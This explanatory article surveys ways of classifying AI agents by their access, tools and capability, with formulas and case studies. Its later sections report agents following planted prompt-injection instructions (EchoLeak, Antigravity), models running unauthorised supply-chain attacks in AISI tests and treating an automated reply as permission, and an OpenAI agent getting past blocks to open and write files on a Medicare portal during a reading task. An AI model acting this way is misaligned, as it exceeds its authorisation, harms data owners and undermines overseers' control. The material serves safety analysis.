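# Classifying AI agents by what they can access and do

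## How an AI agent acts, and how its access is described

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions, through tools, to reach a goal. A tool is a function, such as a web search, a file editor or a payment service, that the model can call to read or change something outside itself. Companies now use agents to write software, handle customer service and run office workflows.

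Two agents that run on the same model can have very different access. One might only read a folder of documents and answer questions about them, while another has a company's passwords and operates its computers. An access class is a category of agents based on what they can reach and do. Classes are usually separated by whether the agent only reads or also writes, whether it works in a sandbox (an enclosed computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting other systems) or on the open internet, whether it has one application or a whole computer, and whether it can move money, contact people or operate machines. Operating systems and phones sorted programs in similar ways long before agents existed.

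### One task through the loop

A language model takes in text and produces text, and other software does everything else. Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model outputs a request in a fixed format, and a program carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives the example of a developer who wants an agent to fix the failing tests in a program's login code. The software around the model, called the harness, sends the model the developer's request and a list of tools with the inputs each one takes. In the first turn, the model requests a shell command to run the tests (a shell is a program that executes typed commands). The harness runs the command and returns the output, which shows three failures. In the second turn, the model requests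 the contents of two files. In the third, it requests an edit to one of them and another run of the tests, which now pass. In the fourth, it writes a message without requesting a tool, and the loop ends.

Much of the control over an agent is applied after the model requests an action and before the harness executes it. Anthropic's software lets a developer list tools that run without approval, block others, and choose a mode that determines how the rest are handled. Rules can also apply to single commands, for example by allowing the shell to run only one program. When the harness refuses a call, the model receives a rejection message instead of the result and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Blocking one call therefore may not stop the agent from pursuing the same goal another way.

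*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, appends each tool's output to the prompt and sends the whole history back to the model. The user's instructions and the contents of a stranger's file therefore end up in the same input. The sandbox that Codex describes to the model covers only Codex's own shell tool. Tools that a user connects through MCP (the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to tools) have to enforce their own limits, so an agent described as sandboxed may have some tools that run outside the sandbox.

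### Model, tools, environment, privileges

Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, writes an agent as a tuple:

A = (M, T, E, P)

M is the language model, T the set of tools, E the execution environment, and P the authority and privileges available to the agent. For the agent that fixed the tests, T is a shell, a file reader and an editor. E might be the developer's laptop or a container, an isolated environment on a shared machine. P is whatever the agent can do from there, including using any credentials it finds. A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder act under some identity.

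P is the easiest of the four to overlook, because much of it comes with the environment without anyone deliberately granting it. Security engineers call this ambient authority. If the container holds keys to a company's cloud storage, any shell command the agent runs can use them, even if the tool list has no entry for storage. According to Goel, the risk arises when P exceeds what the task requires and spreads through calls to T, particularly when text from outsiders influences those calls.

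The tuple has no place for how often the agent must stop and ask, which is a separate matter from what it can reach.

### Action space and autonomy

An agent's action space is the set of actions that its tools and their permissions allow. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, distinguishes this from autonomy, the degree to which the agent can decide how to act towards a goal. Autonomy depends on the agent's instructions and on how closely people are involved.

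Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, tie autonomy to the user's remaining role. They distinguish five roles, ordered from the least to the most autonomous agent: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They also give two examples showing that autonomy and reach can differ. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has almost no reach, but it may run all day in the background without supervision, which makes it highly autonomous. Another agent may have many tools but still check with its user before continuing. They argue that developers can deliberately choose the level of autonomy, even when the model, tools and environment stay fixed.

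Codex makes the separation concrete, because its users control the two things with two settings. As OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lays out, the sandbox mode limits what Codex can technically do, and the approval policy governs when it must stop for permission. Here is the same agent in four set-ups:

| Sandbox mode | Approval policy | What Codex can do unasked | When it stops for approval |
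|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Never ask | Read files | Never |
| Project folder | Ask on request | Read files; edit and run commands in the folder | Before editing elsewhere or using the network |
| Project folder | Never ask | Read files; edit and run commands in the folder | Never |
| None | Never ask | Read, edit and run commands without file or network limits | Never |

The two project-folder set-ups have the same sandbox but differ in autonomy. The three that never ask for approval differ in what they can reach. Sorting these agents by autonomy alone would therefore group the one that cannot change any files with the one that has full access to the machine, a set-up that OpenAI labels dangerous and does not recommend.

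Autonomy and access are not fully independent. Codex can go outside the project folder with a user's approval, but it has to stay inside when it cannot ask. Of the two project-folder agents, the one that cannot ask is therefore both more autonomous and more confined. The answer to a request may also not come from a person, since Codex users can route eligible approval requests to a second AI agent. Feng and colleagues' definition of a user allows for this because it includes other AI systems.

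### Permission and authority

Suppose a company gives an agent only one permission, which is to file tickets in the IT support system. A separate script monitors the ticket queue and restarts any server that a ticket reports as frozen. The agent has no permissions on any server, but it can restart one by filing a ticket that reports it as frozen.

Describing this example requires the distinction between permission and authority that Mark Miller and Jonathan Shapiro drew in their 2003 paper *Paradigm Regained*. They work in capability security, where a program can act only on things it holds a reference to. Permission covers what a program may do to objects it can access directly. Authority covers all the effects it can cause, including those it causes through permitted interactions with other programs. In the paper's example, Alice may read a password file and Bob may not. If Alice sends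 Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file even though he never has permission.

Bob's authority depends on who holds which permissions and on how Alice behaves. The ticket agent's authority likewise depends on both its permissions and what the script does, which makes authority hard to audit. A complete list of the agent's permissions would include nothing about servers. If an engineer rewrote the script to delete machines instead of restarting them, the agent's authority would grow even though nobody had changed the agent.

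Miller and Shapiro show that an auditor can use the permissions across a whole system to put a conservative bound on what an agent can do. If no chain of permitted interactions leads from the agent to the server, the agent cannot restart it by any legitimate channel. If a chain exists, the agent may be able to restart the server, and the auditor has to examine what the programs along the chain do. That is feasible when the link is a short script, and presumably much harder when it is another language model, because nobody can work out a model's behaviour from its code. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues later proposed formal definitions of permission and authority, and of the bounds on them, in *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016).

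Goel describes a case close to everyday practice, in which an agent works inside a tightly sealed container but has permission to start an automated pipeline of the kind many software teams use to test and release new code. The pipeline runs with production credentials, network connections and the right to deploy. If the agent can also write the scripts that the pipeline executes, the container's restrictions are a poor guide to what the agent can do.

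Policy documents use "authority" more narrowly than Miller does. IMDA gives it as a synonym for action space, and the World Economic Forum (2025) uses it in much the same sense when it calls a robot vacuum cleaner "low-authority, medium-autonomy". Miller's wider meaning is worth keeping because the narrower one makes the ticket agent look harmless by definition.

### Least privilege

Under the rule of least privilege, a program should have only the permissions its task needs. Miller and Shapiro point out that nobody is sure whether the original rule meant least permission or least authority, and they consider the difference enormous. The ticket agent has least permission, but whether it also has least authority depends on the script.

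Two Unix commands can make the same copy of a file but need different access. The command "cp" receives two file names and opens the files itself, so it must run with permission to open any file the user might name. With shell redirection, the command "cat" receives two files that the shell has already opened, and it could do its job with access to nothing else. An agent tool that accepts any file path resembles "cp", while a tool that hands over one chosen document resembles "cat".

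Goel also ran a small test of restricting an agent's access. The agent, built on the model GPT-5.1, had five tools, including file tools and a shell. In a task that needed only the file tools, it overstepped the task's scope in four of ten runs. When Goel restricted the tool list, it stayed within scope in every run. Completed tasks fell from seven in ten to six, but that difference is too small to be meaningful with so few runs. In a second scenario, the agent accessed secrets stored in its environment in all ten runs. After Goel removed the secrets, it accessed none and still finished every task. The scenarios were synthetic, and Goel offers the numbers as an illustration, not as an estimate of how common such behaviour is.

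### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads. The World Economic Forum's *From chatbots to personal assistants* (2026) notes that this material can be an email, a document or a web page. Prompt injection works because the agent's loop puts tool results into the same input as the user's request. The harness labels the parts, but the model itself has to treat a sentence in a retrieved file as information rather than an order.

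In Goel's test, the agent followed instructions planted in a code repository in nine of ten runs. A content filter reduced that to five, making it the weakest of the four defences tested. Goel attributes the filter's weakness to the difficulty of telling planted instructions from legitimate material when they sit in text the task requires. The other three defences removed a tool, removed a secret or checked a script before it ran, and each reduced unsafe behaviour to zero. One model and ten runs per condition are weak evidence for a general claim, but the results make sense because limits on T and P still hold after the model has been fooled.

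### The CAISI taxonomy and its grid

In January 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) hosted about 140 experts at a workshop on agent tools. The workshop produced two taxonomies, which CAISI published that August in NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*.

The first sorts tools by what they enable a model to do:

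- Perception tools are sensors in a broad sense, among them databases, internet search, a view of the screen and voice input.
- Reasoning tools help with planning, with analysis (scratchpads, calculators, simulations) and with managing resources such as memory.
- Action tools affect the environment directly. They cover authentication (logins, wallets), computer use, running code, software extensions such as a calendar, physical extensions such as a robotic arm, contact with humans such as phone calls, and dealings with other agents.

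This works well as an inventory but is a rough guide to risk, since a calendar and a social media account fall under the same type.

The second taxonomy crosses the permissions on a tool with the environment in which it works, and gives an example for each combination:

| Environment | Read-only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Answering from a fixed document collection | Using one application's interface | Coding agent in a trusted repository |
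| Untrusted | Deep research on the web | Browser use | Computer use |

Read-only access lets an agent retrieve information from a system but not change it, while write access lets it change the system's state. "Constrained write" covers tools that can change things only in restricted ways. A computer-use agent, in the last cell, operates a computer by viewing the screen, clicking and typing, as a person does. The rows roughly track how easily a stranger's text can reach the model, and the columns how much the agent could then change. A cell describes a configuration more than a product. Codex, for example, could occupy the first cell, the last, or several between, depending on its settings.

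The grid captures one of seven approaches that the workshop participants raised. The others included the severity and reversibility of an action, how well people can monitor it, how reliably the model uses the tool, and autonomy. Because the grid leaves these out, deleting a draft and deleting a customer database can share a cell, as do the two project-folder versions of Codex. Singapore's framework counts several of the omitted properties among its risk factors. NIST presents the grid as a starting point and invites others to add finer levels of write access and trust. Trust needs finer levels because a repository that a team considers safe stops being safe when an outsider's contribution contains planted instructions. OpenAI's default web search, which uses a stored index instead of live pages, also falls somewhere between the two rows.

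The grid also leaves out authority. The ticket agent would sit under constrained write in a trusted environment, the least severe cell that allows writing, no matter what the script does with its tickets. Agents also usually hold several tools at once. An agent that reads the open web and writes to an internal database combines a tool from the bottom row with one from the top, and neither cell describes the path from a stranger's web page to the company's records.

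## Access and model capability as separate sources of risk

A model that only recommends trades can lose its user money if the user takes bad advice, while the same model connected to a brokerage account can lose the money on its own. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) use a very similar example in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* and observe that the profile of a single underlying model "may vary hugely" with its environment and tools. On this view, an agent's risk comes from both the model's capability, meaning what it can do with suitable access, and the access itself.

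Access matters partly because people lose a chance to intervene once an agent acts. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) point out that software can filter a harmful sentence before anyone reads it but cannot filter an email that an agent has already sent. They add that an agent can compound harm over a sequence of tool calls, whereas the harm from a single piece of text is bounded.

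### Expected harm and the worst case

Let A be the agent's action space and m the model. The expected harm of the agent's next action is

E[H] = Σ p(a) · h(a), summed over every action a in A

where p(a) is the probability that model m takes action a, and h(a) is the harm if it does. For simplicity, treat h(a) as a fixed amount. It has to include everything that follows from the action, even through other programs, so for the agent that files IT tickets it includes the server that a script then restarts. The tools and permissions determine which actions appear in the sum. The model and its instructions determine how likely each one is. For a longer task, the same formula applies to whole sequences of actions.

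The worst case ignores the probabilities:

W(A) = the largest h(a) among the actions in A

If a developer adds an action b, the new worst case is the larger of W(A) and h(b), so it cannot be less than W(A). The agent can still do everything it could do before, even if the new tool looks purely protective. For example, an agent with a new backup tool can still delete a database without backing it up first. If the harness forces a backup before every deletion, the worst case falls because the developer has removed the option of deleting without one.

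Expected harm can move in either direction, because the probabilities have to add up to one and a new action takes some of its share from the old ones. Suppose an agent receives a fake invoice. Here are its options before and after it gains the ability to ask an accountant, with invented numbers:

| Action | Harm | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the invoice | $1,000 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
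| Send it back | $50 of staff time | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Ask the accountant | $10 of staff time | Not available | 0.7 |
| **Expected harm** | | **$620** | **$212** |

The new option cuts expected harm by about two thirds and leaves the worst case at $1,000. But if the accountant approves every invoice without looking, asking leads to the same $1,000 loss instead of the $10 harm in the third row.

### What a limit on each error is worth

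Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and gets 10 of them wrong. If no error can cost more than $50, the errors cost at most $500 in total. If each error could instead cost up to $100,000, the maximum would be $1,000,000, even though the model and its error rate are the same.

A better model could also reduce the second agent's expected losses to $500, but on the same assumptions its error rate would have to fall by a factor of 2,000, from one in 1,000 actions to one in two million. Even then, a single error could cost $100,000.

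The calculation's weak point is that it takes the number of errors as given, when errors can share a cause. If planted instructions take over the agent at the start of the run, all 10,000 actions could be wrong, and the maximum losses become $500,000 and $1 billion. A limit on each payment therefore needs to be combined with a limit on the total.

### Empowerment

Both formulas require someone to put a number on harm. Klyubin and colleagues proposed a measure in 2005, called empowerment, that avoids this by looking only at how much control an agent has. Empowerment is the most information that an agent's actions can carry into its later observations. If X is the action and S is what the agent observes afterwards, then

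Empowerment = max I(X; S) = max Σ p(x) · p(s|x) · log₂[p(s|x) / p(s)]

The sum is over all actions and observations, and the maximum is over all probability distributions over the agent's actions. I(X; S) is the mutual information, the number of bits the observation provides about the action. Because of the maximum, the result depends on what the agent could do, not on what the model tends to do.

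Suppose an agent can set a support ticket to one of four statuses and then read the status back. If every command works, each action leads to a different observation, and the agent's empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, the maximum reached by choosing each status a quarter of the time. If the screen shows two of the statuses identically, the agent can produce only three distinguishable results, and its empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

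Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest empowerment as one way to measure an agent's causal impact on a scale from 0 to 1, with boundaries between constrained, intermediate and comprehensive impact at 0.33 and 0.67. Empowerment is measured in bits and can exceed 1, so fitting it to this scale would require dividing by a maximum, which they do not specify.

The larger problem is that empowerment measures influence rather than harm. An agent that can choose among 1,024 desktop wallpapers has 10 bits of empowerment, while an agent that can only switch a hospital's power on or off has 1 bit. Empowerment also misses effects the agent never observes, such as those of an email to a stranger who doesn't reply.

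Empowerment can also overstate an agent's influence. An agent that chooses which of 1,024 different files to open determines what it sees next, so it has 10 bits of empowerment even though it changes nothing. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that empowerment approaches zero for agents that only observe, but this is true only if the agent cannot choose what to observe.

### The efficacy matrix

For practical use, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer a simpler tool. They define efficacy as an agent's ability to perceive and causally affect its environment, and they rate it from E.0 to E.5 by combining the agent's degree of impact with the type of environment:

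| Impact within the environment | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only: cannot change anything | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |
| Constrained: local, temporary changes | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Intermediate: substantial, lasting changes | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Comprehensive: approaches full control | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

A simulated environment has controlled boundaries, and operators can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people who interpret or act on its output. In a physical environment, the agent acts directly on material objects, and the effects may be irreversible.

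Below the top row, every step down or to the right adds one level, so a robot with constrained impact gets the same rating, E.3, as an agent with comprehensive control of a simulation. It is hard to see why those two should need the same oversight. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the ratings heuristics and say that the weights may need adjusting and that speed, scale and reversibility could be added. The zeros in the top row are also questionable, since reading can itself lead to harm.

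A bigger gap is that none of the three columns fits ordinary software agents. An agent that transfers money or deletes a company's live database does not act in a simulation, need a person to carry out its decisions, or handle material objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own trading example is an agent of this kind.

The matrix also doesn't separate access from capability. An agent's row depends on how much it can control outcomes, so a better model could move it down a row even if its tools stay the same.

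### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

A cleaner separation comes from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) look for ways to reduce the risk that people lose control of AI systems. They argue that regulators cannot yet base rules on capabilities, because researchers disagree about which ones matter and at what level they become dangerous. They therefore set aside what is inside the model and concentrate on three things around it:

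- **Deployment context** is the intended use together with the specific environment. A military system that transliterates archive documents and one that helps select targets share an environment, but only the second is in a high-stakes context.
- **Affordances** are the resources and opportunities in the environment through which the system can affect the world, such as internet access or the ability to run code. Stix and colleagues credit this definition to Sharkey and colleagues (2024).
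- **Permissions** are the authorisations to use the model's capabilities through those affordances.

An agent can post to a social media site only if it has both a connection to the site and permission to publish there. It might have one without the other, such as when it can read the site but not publish. In the expected-harm formula, affordances and permissions together determine which actions are in A, while the deployment context strongly affects how much harm each action can do.

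Stix and colleagues advise policymakers and other decision-makers to ask whether the task needs each affordance, then list every action the affordance would make possible, and then use permissions to block as many of the dangerous ones as they can. They would reject deployment in some contexts, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the safeguards. They concede that these restrictions also make a system less useful, so there will be economic and strategic pressure to loosen them.

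The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adopts the framework under slightly different names: criticality (the importance of the systems the AI interacts with), access (the resources and channels through which it can affect the world) and permissions. Together these describe the deployment environment. For example, an AI system with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks. According to the report, a loss-of-control scenario would require three factors: the deployment environment, sufficient capabilities and a propensity to use them harmfully. Stix belongs to the report's writing group, so the report's use of the framework is not independent support for it.

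Stix and colleagues do not quantify risk. Seeing how much access matters requires experiments that change access and keep the model the same.

### Experiments with the same model

In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 10 harmful requests to GPT-4o, both on its own and inside a web agent, and ran each request three times per set-up. On its own, GPT-4o refused in all 30 runs. The web agent went along with the request without any refusal in 14 of its 30 runs and completed the harmful task in 10.

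This looks like a large effect of access, but the web agent differed from the plain model in other ways too. Its software rephrased the user's request and copied it into the system prompt, the part of the input that normally holds the developer's instructions. It also had the model choose its actions one step at a time. Chiang and colleagues added these components in stages:

| Set-up | Clear refusals | Harmful tasks completed |
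|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on its own | 100% | Cannot act |
| Request also placed in the system prompt | 93.3% | Cannot act |
| Actions also chosen one step at a time | 73.3% | Cannot act |
| Full web agent, with web pages and a history of its actions | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| Full web agent on real websites instead of mock-ups | 10.0% | 3.3% |

More than half of the fall in refusals between the plain model and the full agent occurred before the model was connected to a browser. When Chiang and colleagues gave the plain model a list of available actions and instructions for using them, without moving the request into the system prompt, it still refused everything. They conclude that providing an action space makes an agent more vulnerable, but their results support this only when the request is also moved into the system prompt. When they turned off the full agent's rephrasing of the request, clear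 refusals rose by 13.3 percentage points.

With 10 requests, a difference of 6.7 points is just two runs, so the smaller steps could easily be noise. The study shows that building an agent around a model can weaken its refusals, but not that access alone was responsible.

The final row suggests a different effect. On real websites, the agent refused much less often, but it also completed fewer harmful tasks, only one in 30 runs, because the pages were too complicated for it to navigate. Li and colleagues found more generally that the realism of a test environment systematically affects how safe agents appear to be.

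Goel's tests used GPT-5.1 throughout and changed access more directly. Shortening the tool list and removing secrets from the environment each brought unsafe behaviour to zero. This was largely inevitable, since an agent cannot misuse a shell it doesn't have or read a secret that isn't there.

Restricting the agent's access added little time. Removing the secrets added about 23 seconds, and shortening the tool list added about 36. The content filter, which left the agent's access unchanged, added more than 3,200 seconds because of repeated attempts.

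Goel counted a run as unsafe if the agent went beyond the scope of its task, whether or not it caused harm. In the scenario with the excess tools, none of the runs that went beyond scope leaked secrets. A lower rate of unsafe behaviour is therefore evidence about p(a) but gives little information about h(a).

### The same access with different models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared OpenAI models in a simulated security exercise and recorded whether they attacked software outside the exercise's scope. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack, which compromises software that other systems rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

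The difference between the 6.3% and 29.2% completion rates can't come from access if the simulated exercise was the same. It may not come from capability alone either, because a completion rate depends on both whether a model can carry out an attack and whether it attempts one without authorisation. Help Net Security quotes AISI as finding that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned attack activities at a higher rate than the other models, which suggests that the models differed in how likely they were to attempt an attack as well as in skill.

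The tests also show how a request for help can fail to reduce harm. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, so the figures do not apply to the product customers use. AISI considers the main limitation to be that the models may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently as a result.

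A second AISI test comes closer to isolating capability by assigning the attack as the task. The models had to gain administrative control of part of a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which had strong defences and no deliberately planted weakness. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was also faster than GPT-6 Astra, with a median run of 15.4 hours against 42.6.

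These results apply to a network with no human defenders and to models without their usual safeguards. A configuration error also let the models reach protected internal services from the start, which AISI had not intended, although they still had no login credentials. Assuming Sol had the same access, the error doesn't explain why it failed, but it does make the other models' successes weaker evidence that an attacker could get in from outside.

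Li and colleagues give a reason not to reduce the model's contribution to a single safety score. They ranked twelve models on each of four agent-safety benchmarks. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement. A model that looks relatively safe on one kind of task may therefore look relatively unsafe on another.

### How the two interact

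If Astra gained administrative control through the same network access with which Sol made no progress, then access does not add a fixed amount of risk, because a more capable model can do more with what it can reach. Conversely, Stix and colleagues note that a system's affordances partly determine how close it gets to the limit of its capabilities. This interaction is a serious objection to any rating that scores capability and access separately and adds the scores.

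Multiplying the scores would handle the Zero Energy result better, because a model with no relevant ability would score zero whatever its access. But it would give misleading answers in other cases. Deleting the wrong folder takes very little skill, and a more capable model may be less likely to do it. With the same tools, greater capability can reduce accidents while increasing the damage from deliberate attacks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also argues against multiplying capability, autonomy and access in one universal formula, because their importance depends on how the harm would occur.

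The expected-harm formula allows for the interaction because its probabilities depend on both the model and the actions available to it. A long sequence of steps that breaks into a network may be technically available to both Sol and Astra, but the probability that Sol carries it out is close to zero. The objection does rule out the stronger claim that access and capability have independent effects. The two are still separate in that a developer can change one without changing the other.

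The worst case depends less on the model. If a bank refuses all payments above $50 from an agent's account, no model, however capable, can make a larger one from that account. But such a limit works only if it is enforced, and enforcement can depend on the model's capability. According to Help Net Security, AISI cautions that sandboxes could become less reliable as models get better at escaping them. Stix and colleagues also expect that advanced systems might persuade people to grant them more access, and some agents can already widen their own access during a task. An access rating that was accurate for one model may therefore be too low for its successor, even if nobody has changed the tools or permissions.

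Properly measuring how access and capability interact would require testing several models at several levels of access in the same experiment. AISI's plans for Zero Energy partly meet this requirement. According to Mathur, the next version will have two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. If AISI runs weaker and stronger models from each position, it can compare how much starting inside helps each of them.

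## Are read-only agents low risk?

An agent with read-only access to a customer database can't delete a record or change a price. If the database itself rejects all writes, this holds no matter how capable the model is or who has taken control of it. Several classification schemes put read-only agents in their lowest class, and this guarantee is the best argument for doing so.

Amazon Web Services' *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts agents into four scopes. The lowest, "No Agency", is for read-only agents, such as one that searches calendars for a free hour but cannot book the meeting. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise give an efficacy of zero to any agent that only observes.

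Iyer and Babu (2026) also treat read-only tools as low risk in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, which describes software that decides which tools an agent can see at each step. Low-risk tools need no authorisation and carry a penalty of 0, compared with 1 for medium-risk tools, such as one that moves a file, and 4 for high-risk tools, such as one that sends an email or transfers money. The penalties add up over a plan, so a plan that opens every file in a company's archive has a total penalty of zero. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their risk levels do not account for tools that are harmless alone but dangerous in combination with others.

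A read-only guarantee protects the database from changes, but not the people whose data is in it or anyone who relies on what the agent reports. Reading can lead to harm in four ways: the agent can disclose what it read, its requests can carry data outward, people or programs can act on its answers, and the reading can itself be a breach.

### Disclosure of what the agent read

Suppose a company's assistant can read personnel files to help managers. An employee asks what a colleague earns, and the assistant answers. The assistant has changed no records, but the company cannot undo the disclosure.

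A read-only agent can be what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that uses its own access on behalf of someone who lacks that access. AWS warns against letting people do things through an agent that they aren't entitled to do themselves. The usual remedy is to have the agent read with the permissions of whoever is asking. That works in a private conversation, but if the agent posts a summary in a channel with 50 members, some of them may have no right to see the source.

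The size of this risk depends almost entirely on what data the agent can read. An agent that reads the canteen menu and one that reads medical records can have identical permissions, so the label "read-only" does not distinguish them.

### Requests that carry data outward

To open a web page, a program sends the page's address to the server that hosts it. The web's technical standard classes this kind of request as safe because the sender is not asking the server to change anything. But the server's owner can see the whole address, which can contain almost any text, such as the words someone types into a search engine.

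Suppose an agent can freely choose 1,000 characters of an address from an alphabet of 64 symbols (the upper-case and lower-case letters, the ten digits and two punctuation marks). Each character carries log₂ 64 = 6 bits, so one request carries

1,000 × 6 = 6,000 bits = 750 bytes

That is enough for 23 encryption keys of 256 bits each, or 112 sixteen-digit card numbers. A one-megabyte file would take 1,334 requests, which a program can easily send.

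Restricting an agent to a list of approved pages reduces how much data it can leak but doesn't prevent leaks. If the agent can open any of 1,024 fixed pages, each choice of page carries log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, so leaking a 256-bit key takes 26 requests. The attacker would also need to see which pages the agent opened, which makes the attack much harder. The restriction is probably good enough for most purposes.

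An agent may be able to pass information to an attacker without a web tool. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, notes that loading an image or giving the user a link to click can also do this. If the application that displays the agent's answer loads images automatically, an image link in the answer can send the information.

An assistant that only reads and answers can still leak data. In June 2025, the company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using an employee's emails and documents. An attacker could send the employee an email containing hidden instructions, which Copilot might later retrieve while answering an unrelated question. Its answer could then cause the employee's software to send private data to the attacker, without a click from the employee. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that it had not affected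 any customers.

Willison's page *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* (2025) describes a similar demonstration by the security company PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Instructions hidden in a web page led the agent to collect credentials and code, then open a malicious site. Antigravity is not read-only, but the agent leaked the data by visiting a web page.

### Answers on which people or programs act

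An agent reads suppliers' emails and tells an accounts clerk which bank account to pay. If a fraudster's email changes the agent's answer, the clerk sends the money to the fraudster. The agent has no access to the bank, but in Miller and Shapiro's terms it has some authority over payments, because the clerk acts on what it reports.

AWS's lowest scope requires a person to act before anything changes. This protects the company only if the clerk has another way to check the account number. If the agent is the clerk's only source, the approval does little more than add a delay. A persuasive agent could make even an informed clerk a weaker check.

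A program may act on the agent's answer without anyone checking it. Suppose a script pays every invoice that the agent labels "approved". The agent outputs only one bit per invoice, but that bit can release any sum the script can pay. Limiting how much information leaves the agent would not help here, although it would help against the second channel.

No attacker is necessary either. An agent that misreads a decimal point can cause the same payment by mistake.

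### Reading that is itself a breach

An agent can do harm just by opening a file, whatever happens afterwards. A hospital employee who looks up a neighbour's records has breached the neighbour's privacy even without telling anyone. Being able to open a file also doesn't mean the agent is allowed to read it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) cautions that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised.

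In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages released by the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the safeguards typical of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent first failed to get non-public data from another government institute, then turned to the Medicare portal.

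The files appear to have been fairly harmless. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). OpenAI told Information Age that the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

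Observers disagreed about whether the agent had broken in. Albanese said it had found a way around blocks that were refusing its requests. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that the site's archived code directed visitors to a section that required no login. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told him it was unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense.

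Later evidence favours Albanese's account. In its email to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, OpenAI wrote that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a private account or password. According to Information Age, the agency's security team then confirmed a vulnerability. Martin's finding may still be correct, since a section open to anyone may also have accepted instructions its owners never intended.

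The agent also seems to have changed something. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports that, according to the authorities, the agent wrote files to an internal server. Martin suggested that these might be chart images, which the portal had long generated automatically when visitors requested charts. But in an email that became public after his article, OpenAI said the model had created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model had deleted data or established ongoing access. This is OpenAI's account of its own agent, and when Martin wrote, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the activity logs.

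The agent in this case was able to write, and did, although its task required only reading. The case is therefore not a clean example of harm by a read-only agent, and classifying the agent by its task would have put it in the wrong class. Martin also cites an analysis by Transluce, a non-profit research lab, which linked agents from the same groups to real attack techniques against other sites during ordinary data-retrieval tasks.

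Unauthorised reading can also go unnoticed for a long time, because copying a record leaves the original in place. OpenAI found the incident in August, during a review of past agent activity, and notified Services Australia on 10 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why its own systems had failed to detect the breach.

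It is less clear whether the agent's conduct was illegal. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news aggregator's account, states that the access broke no current law and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that in November the government accepted a review's recommendations, including mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour by AI models.

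### Bell-LaPadula and Biba

Computer scientists worked out in the 1970s why permission to read needs its own limits. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed a model for keeping military secrets, and Kenneth Biba then adapted its structure to protect information from corruption. Both models give every program and file a level. A higher level means more secret in Bell-LaPadula and more trustworthy in Biba.

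| Model | A program may read a file if | A program may write to a file if |
|---|---|---|
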